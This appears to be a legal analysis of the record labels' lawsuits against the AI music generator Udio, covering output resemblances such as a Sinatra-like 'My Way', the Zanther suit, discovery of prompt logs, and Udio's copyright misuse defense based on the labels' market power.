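For "My Way", the labels entered the song's lyrics and a short prompt that included its title, year and style, along with the names of Sinatra and Jacques Revaux, who co-wrote the music. Udio returned a track called "The Final Bow". The labels said the voice clearly resembled Sinatra's and the melody followed the original in places: one phrase was virtually identical, two were very similar, another was the original shifted up a step, and a fifth used a tune from elsewhere in the song.

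In reply, Udio pointed to the hundreds of other recordings of the song. *Copyright law's nuances pose challenges to AI music suits* mentions that songs accumulate so many versions partly because US law provides a compulsory license for covers. Udio's point is sound as far as the melody goes, because a model could learn it from a dozen covers without processing Sinatra's recording.

But Udio's lawyers quoted the labels' remark about melody and did not address their remark about the voice. Cover versions by other singers would not teach a model to sound like Sinatra, so the voice suggests that the training data included recordings of him, or perhaps of a good impersonator. Those recordings need not have included "My Way", because the model could have learned the voice from his other songs and the tune from other singers.

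Udio also complained that the labels had "flagrantly violated" its terms of service by entering lyrics they had no right to use. That might matter in deciding who is responsible for the output, but it has little bearing on what the model can reproduce.

The labels entered the words of one of the best-known songs of the twentieth century, and Udio set them to music. Either the lyric safeguard was not yet in place, or it missed an easy case. Both are possible, because Udio told the court that its voice filters were in place before the launch but gave no date for the lyric safeguard.

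### Zanther's lawsuit

A new lawsuit relies on a far less famous song. Boles (2026) reports in *Zanther sues Udio over AI song copies and stream ripping* that Zachary T. Bishop, an independent electronic musician from Iowa who performs as Zanther, sued Udio in federal court there on December 4, 2026. Bishop alleges that Udio trained on four of his songs without permission.

In August 2025, according to the complaint, Bishop asked Udio for a song in the style of Zanther, with no other description. About 30 seconds of the result allegedly reproduced much of the chorus of "Tidal Wave", a song he released in 2024. In June 2026 he tried three more prompts, each naming one of his songs, and he says one output contained a synthesizer line substantially similar to his own.

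These are allegations, and Udio had not responded publicly when Boles wrote. If the "Tidal Wave" comparison is accurate, it would be more awkward for Udio than the one with "My Way". Bishop supplied no lyrics, and a little-known song from 2024 is unlikely to have hundreds of cover versions for the model to have learned the chorus from. The test also came more than a year after Udio described its safeguards to the court, and a filter that looks for famous names might not recognize Zanther's.

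Bishop wants the court to order Udio to destroy its copies of his songs, including any in model weights derived from them, to the extent necessary to stop the infringement. For the order to cover the weights, he would probably have to show that the model still contains some part of his music, which Udio denies.

### What the resemblances prove

Udio's best argument is that an output's resemblance to a song is weak evidence that it copies a particular recording. The same melody can exist in many versions, short phrases can match by accident, and all the published examples come from people who were looking for similarities. Research on other models somewhat supports the view that most outputs are not copies.

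That argument was more useful in 2024, before Sony had fingerprint matches from the training files.

The labels' best argument against filters is that they are suing over the copies made for training, and blocking an output years later does not undo that copying.

Filters still matter to fair use, and Udio can compare its own to the limits that helped Google win its case over scanned books. But Google's limits were specific enough for a court to examine, while Udio has so far described its filters in a sentence or two.

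### The prompt and output logs

The best evidence of how Udio behaves in ordinary use may come from the sample of logs it must give Sony by December 18, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, neither the court's order nor the parties' letter specifies the sample's size or whose prompts it will include.

A representative sample of prompts and outputs could show how often people ask for a named artist or paste in existing lyrics, and what Udio gives them. Sony could compare the outputs with its recordings, using audio fingerprinting to detect copied audio and musicologists to compare melodies. If close matches were rare, Udio would have much better support for its claim than it has offered so far.

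A small sample could easily miss rare copying. If one output in 10,000 repeated a recognizable passage, a random sample of 1,000 outputs would have about a 90 percent chance of containing no such copies. Yet at the rate reported in 2024, Udio would be producing about 86 of them a day. Logs from 2026 would also be of little use for judging the filters of 2024.

The logs could also reopen the question of whether Udio's outputs infringe, which Udio has treated as closed. When Udio quoted the labels' statement that they were not alleging infringing outputs, it left out the word "presently" and the condition that followed. The labels had reserved the right to make that claim if discovery revealed that outputs "directly or indirectly recapture portions of the Copyrighted Recordings". Sony might struggle to add such a claim to the original case now that Hellerstein has refused to let it expand the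 list of works, but its second suit is still at an early stage.

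## The claim that the labels were suppressing competition

Udio has one defense that doesn't depend on what its model learned or produces, which is that the labels misused their copyrights. If a court agreed, it could refuse to enforce those copyrights even if the training was not fair use. In the August 2024 answer, Udio's lawyers introduce this defense with a short history of people in the music business fearing new technology. The history has no legal force of its own, and it is weaker evidence against the labels than the lawyers imply.

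### Earlier fears about music technology

The labels had warned in their complaint that machine-made songs could saturate the market and drown out real recordings. Udio called this "a familiar refrain from incumbents in the music industry" and gave four earlier examples.

| Technology | Who objected | Did its makers need to copy the objectors' recordings? |
|---|---|---|
| Records, 1930s | Musicians, who feared that records would replace orchestras | No |
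| Synthesizers, 1960s | Leaders of the American Federation of Musicians, who passed a resolution to ban them | No |
| Drum machines, 1982 | A branch of the UK Musicians' Union, which passed a motion to ban them | No |
| Video recorders, early 1980s | The RIAA, which backed efforts to block their distribution | No, but buyers used them to copy broadcasts |

Musicians and their unions raised three of these four objections. In the 1930s, record companies were selling the product that the musicians feared. The examples show that people in music have predicted ruin from tools that later became ordinary, which is a fair reason to doubt the labels' gloomier forecasts. But the objectors may have been right about their own prospects, because an invention can enlarge the music business and still put orchestra players out of work.

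The labels also object to how Udio built its model. The synthesizer analogy doesn't address that objection, because a company could build a synthesizer that replaced a string section without copying anyone's records.

The video recorder dispute is the closest comparison, because it was about copyright and involved the labels' trade group. The defendant, Sony, made the Betamax recorder and did not yet own a record company. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled for Sony, holding that taping a broadcast to watch later is fair use. But those viewers were at home taping programs they could already watch for free, while Udio made its own copies to build a commercial product.

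Udio's lawyers left out Napster, the file-sharing service that record companies sued in 1999. The record companies won, and licensed services later took Napster's place.

In its public statement in June, Udio had described the history more gently, saying that once-feared inventions, including recorded sound, went on to earn billions of dollars for artists, labels and publishers. By August, it called the labels' conduct toward AI "brazen".

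### What counts as copyright misuse

Judges developed the misuse defense to stop owners from using a copyright to control things it doesn't cover. Udio's lawyers named three ways to prove it:

1. The owner violated antitrust law.
2. The owner illegally extended its monopoly in some other way.
3. The owner violated the public policies behind copyright law.

Udio took its list of situations where the defense applies from a 2015 concurring opinion by one appeals judge in California, in a dispute between Omega and Costco. She wrote that courts "often" apply the defense in these situations. Udio left out "often" when it pleaded the defense, which makes the list sound like a settled rule.

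Two older cases that Udio cites illustrate misuse better. In Lasercomb v. Reynolds (1990), a software company's standard license barred customers from developing competing software for 99 years. In Practice Management v. American Medical Association (1997), the association had licensed its medical billing codes to a federal agency on the condition that the agency use no rival system. Both owners had used a license to restrict products that their copyrights did not cover.

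The Ninth Circuit's *17.25 Copyright—Affirmative Defense—Copyright Misuse*, a guide to jury instructions, explains that an owner who misuses a copyright cannot enforce it during the period of misuse, but the copyright remains valid. An owner who ends the misuse can eventually sue again.

A defendant can raise copyright misuse without having been harmed by it. The defendants in *Lasercomb* had never signed the restrictive license, but the court let them use the defense because the doctrine protects the public rather than compensating a victim. So Udio would not have to prove that the labels turned it away. Udio also pleads unclean hands, an older doctrine that usually requires the misconduct to have harmed the defendant.

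### The defense in New York

The misuse cases that Udio cites come from the federal appeals courts that cover California and Virginia. *Copyright and Trademark Misuse*, a legal reference work, lists five federal appeals courts that have recognized the defense, but not the one that covers New York. No appeals court has rejected the defense outright, and trial courts in nearly every other circuit have implicitly accepted it.

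Charnelle, in *The Justification and Scope of the Copyright Misuse Doctrine*, suggests that some courts may have been reluctant to apply the doctrine because they regard misuse as only part of antitrust law. If the New York judge takes that view, Udio would have to prove an antitrust violation, and the two less demanding grounds it listed would be of little use.

The New York trial court has at least considered the misuse defense. In *AP v. Meltwater* (2013), a news-monitoring service that had copied Associated Press articles raised misuse and four other defenses. Judge Denise Cote considered them and ruled for the Associated Press. Techdirt's *Sorry Fair Use, Court Says News Clipping Service Infringes On AP Copyrights*, which was sympathetic to Meltwater, reported that the court found neither the company's fair use argument nor its misuse argument compelling.

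Napster had more success against the record companies themselves. In 2002 a federal judge in California let it seek evidence of copyright misuse in how several labels licensed music through joint ventures. Unlike Udio, Napster could show the judge a specific contract with restrictive terms. It went bankrupt before the court resolved the question of misuse.

### The labels' market power

Official documents support Udio's claim that the major labels hold market power. Udio told the court that the labels had exploited this power in anticompetitive ways, and that regulatory proceedings had "adjudicated" the matter. It cited two decisions, both about streaming royalties.

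The Copyright Royalty Board's *Determination of Royalty Rates and Terms for Ephemeral Recording and Webcasting* (2016), known as Web IV, set royalties from 2016 to 2020 for online radio services that choose the songs for the listener. These services can use recordings without each label's consent if they pay the royalties. For 2016, the Board set rates of $0.0022 per play for subscription services and $0.0017 for free ones.

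Udio quotes the Board's statement that the major labels "could" use their "complementary oligopoly power" to prevent price competition among themselves. In a complementary oligopoly, buyers need every seller's product. A streaming service without one major's catalog lacks many songs its customers want, so no major has to undercut the others to win the service's business. Udio presents the quotation as part of its evidence of the labels' conduct, but "could" describes only what they were able to do.

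Udio's other quotation from Web IV better supports its complaint that the majors restrict competition from independent labels. The Board wrote that the majors "commonly include" contract terms against steering, the practice of playing more music from labels that charge less. Such terms were not universal, though. According to a summary of the D.C. Circuit's *SoundExchange, Inc. v. Copyright Royalty Board* (2018), the appeal from Web IV, one of the Board's benchmarks was an agreement between iHeart and Warner that provided for steering.

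Udio relies more heavily on the D.C. Circuit's *Johnson v. Copyright Royalty Board* (2020), which concerned what on-demand streaming services owe songwriters and publishers for compositions. Record labels were not among the parties appealing. The labels' power came up because the Board had tied the songwriters' royalties to a share of what the services pay the labels. The Board raised that share from between about 17 and 22 percent to 26.2 percent and removed the caps that had applied to most types of service. Amazon, Google, Pandora and Spotify objected that this left them exposed to whatever the labels charged.

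Udio told the court that Johnson had found that the major labels "have considerable market power vis-à-vis [licensees]" and had used it to extract excessive royalties. Udio put "[licensees]" in place of the judges' words, "interactive streaming service providers", which makes the sentence seem to cover anyone who wants a license, including an AI company. Udio also left out the sentence's opening words, "As the Board acknowledges", which show that the judges were repeating the Board's view. The judges struck down the new rate structure because the Board had not given the parties fair notice of it, and declined to decide whether the Board had properly accounted for the labels' power.

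The Board's view still deserves some weight. Experts for Spotify and for the songwriters and publishers agreed that the labels' royalties were too high relative to the songwriters'. The Board wrote that record companies could put the streaming services out of business if they chose. One expert partly attributed the labels' high royalties to a less damning cause, which was that songwriters' royalties were so low that they left extra money for the labels to claim.

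Together, the decisions are good evidence that the majors have had power over streaming services, but they do not establish misuse. A royalty board sets prices and does not decide whether anyone broke antitrust law, and charging a high price does not by itself break that law. Neither case dealt with licenses for AI training.

### "No AI" terms

Udio alleged "on information and belief" that the labels had sought license terms "effectively requiring" a broad range of music users to avoid AI products altogether. It named no contract, licensee or date.

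If Udio could prove the allegation, its misuse argument would be much stronger than the one based on the royalty decisions. A label may forbid a streaming service to pass the label's recordings to AI developers, since that only controls the use of its own recordings. If the label also made the service avoid AI tools trained on other people's music, it would be using its copyrights against products they don't cover, as the American Medical Association did. Udio alleges the broader restriction, but the word "effectively" leaves open whether the actual terms are that broad.

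### The alleged refusal to deal

Udio was even more tentative about AI start-ups. It wrote that the facts had "not yet come fully to light", but that the labels, through the RIAA, "may have" answered requests to do business with "one or more concerted refusals to deal". It did not name any start-up that the labels had refused, or say that they had refused Udio itself.

The word "concerted" matters because a label acting alone is generally free to refuse a license, but competitors who agree to refuse together may violate antitrust law. Their agreement prevents a buyer from using one label's offer to bargain with another. The RIAA's role in organizing the lawsuits does not prove such an agreement, since companies with similar claims often sue together.

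A New York case gives Udio some legal support. Music publishers sued Peloton, the exercise company, over songs in its workout videos, and Peloton accused them and their trade association of fixing prices and jointly refusing to deal. According to Nixon Peabody's *Federal antitrust law as a defense to copyright infringement* (2020), Judge Cote agreed that copyright owners may not jointly limit an alleged infringer's ability to acquire future rights, even during a lawsuit. She still dismissed the claims because Peloton had not adequately defined the market the publishers had supposedly harmed, and Udio has not begun to define one.

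The labels can answer much of this by pointing out that enforcing a copyright is not in itself misuse, even against a competitor. Otherwise, an infringer could defeat a lawsuit just by competing with the owner. The labels also wrote in their complaint that AI and human creators could have a "sustainable, complementary relationship", and argued that licensing was the way to achieve it. Udio admitted in its answer that there was room for such a relationship. Court rules did not require the labels to reply to Udio's affirmative defenses, so they have not had to answer the misuse allegations point by point.

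### Competition after the licenses

Universal and Warner granted licenses to Udio in late 2025, and in November 2025 all three majors, including Sony, licensed another AI music company, Klay. These deals make it hard to believe that the labels had an ongoing agreement to boycott AI.

The licenses are weaker evidence about what happened before the lawsuit. The labels could have refused together in 2023 and changed their minds after suing. But because copyright misuse blocks enforcement only while it lasts, Udio would also have to explain why an old refusal should stop Sony from suing now. Sony may want more money or different terms, and holding out alone for those reasons is not a boycott.

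The licenses raise another concern about market power. *Antitrust Regulation of Copyright Markets* (2023) discusses how owners gain such power by gathering many copyrights into one portfolio. A portfolio holding a large share of the world's hits has few competitors, even though each song in it has many. Udio estimated in 2024 that the plaintiffs controlled well over 75 percent of the recordings Americans tend to listen to. If AI companies must license their training data, the major labels might be able to charge them as they have charged streaming services.

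The comparison with streaming is imperfect because a streaming service needs particular songs, whereas a model can learn country music from many different catalogs. An AI company may therefore be able to do without one of the major labels. But a service whose users mostly ask for the style of a favorite artist may find it hard to drop that artist's label.

Judge David Strickler, who dissented from the Board's decision in the songwriters' case, worried that labels could keep their rates high or start their own streaming services and stop licensing the existing ones. Labels might similarly favor the AI music generators they help to build. They can also limit competition through their licensing terms. Udio's licensed service is a "walled garden" that keeps users' creations on the platform and so off the streaming services where they would compete with the labels' recordings. A label can reasonably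 want that limit in exchange for its catalog, but if every major insisted on it, listeners might have little access to AI music outside services the labels had approved.

This concern is about the future market and does little to help Udio's defense. Udio has accepted two of these licenses, so it would be awkward for the company to argue that its own partners' deals are anticompetitive.

### What has become of the defense

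Udio told the court in 2024 that it would use discovery to show "pervasive copyright misuse". In April 2026 it dropped its preliminary statement, which contained the supporting allegations, leaving only one general sentence about an unlawful monopoly. By then it had settled with two of the three companies it had accused.

Udio has not brought an antitrust claim, and no court has ruled on its misuse defense. Document discovery in the original case was nearly over by June 2026, and Udio has added no evidence of misuse to its pleadings. The latest discovery order, which Bot Mutiny reported in December, concerns Udio's logs rather than the labels' contracts.

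Suno is raising the same defense in Massachusetts. PayAuthors reports that Suno's October 2026 answer also pleads misuse and unclean hands, alleging that the labels are trying to extend a monopoly over music. The court there has not ruled on the defense either.
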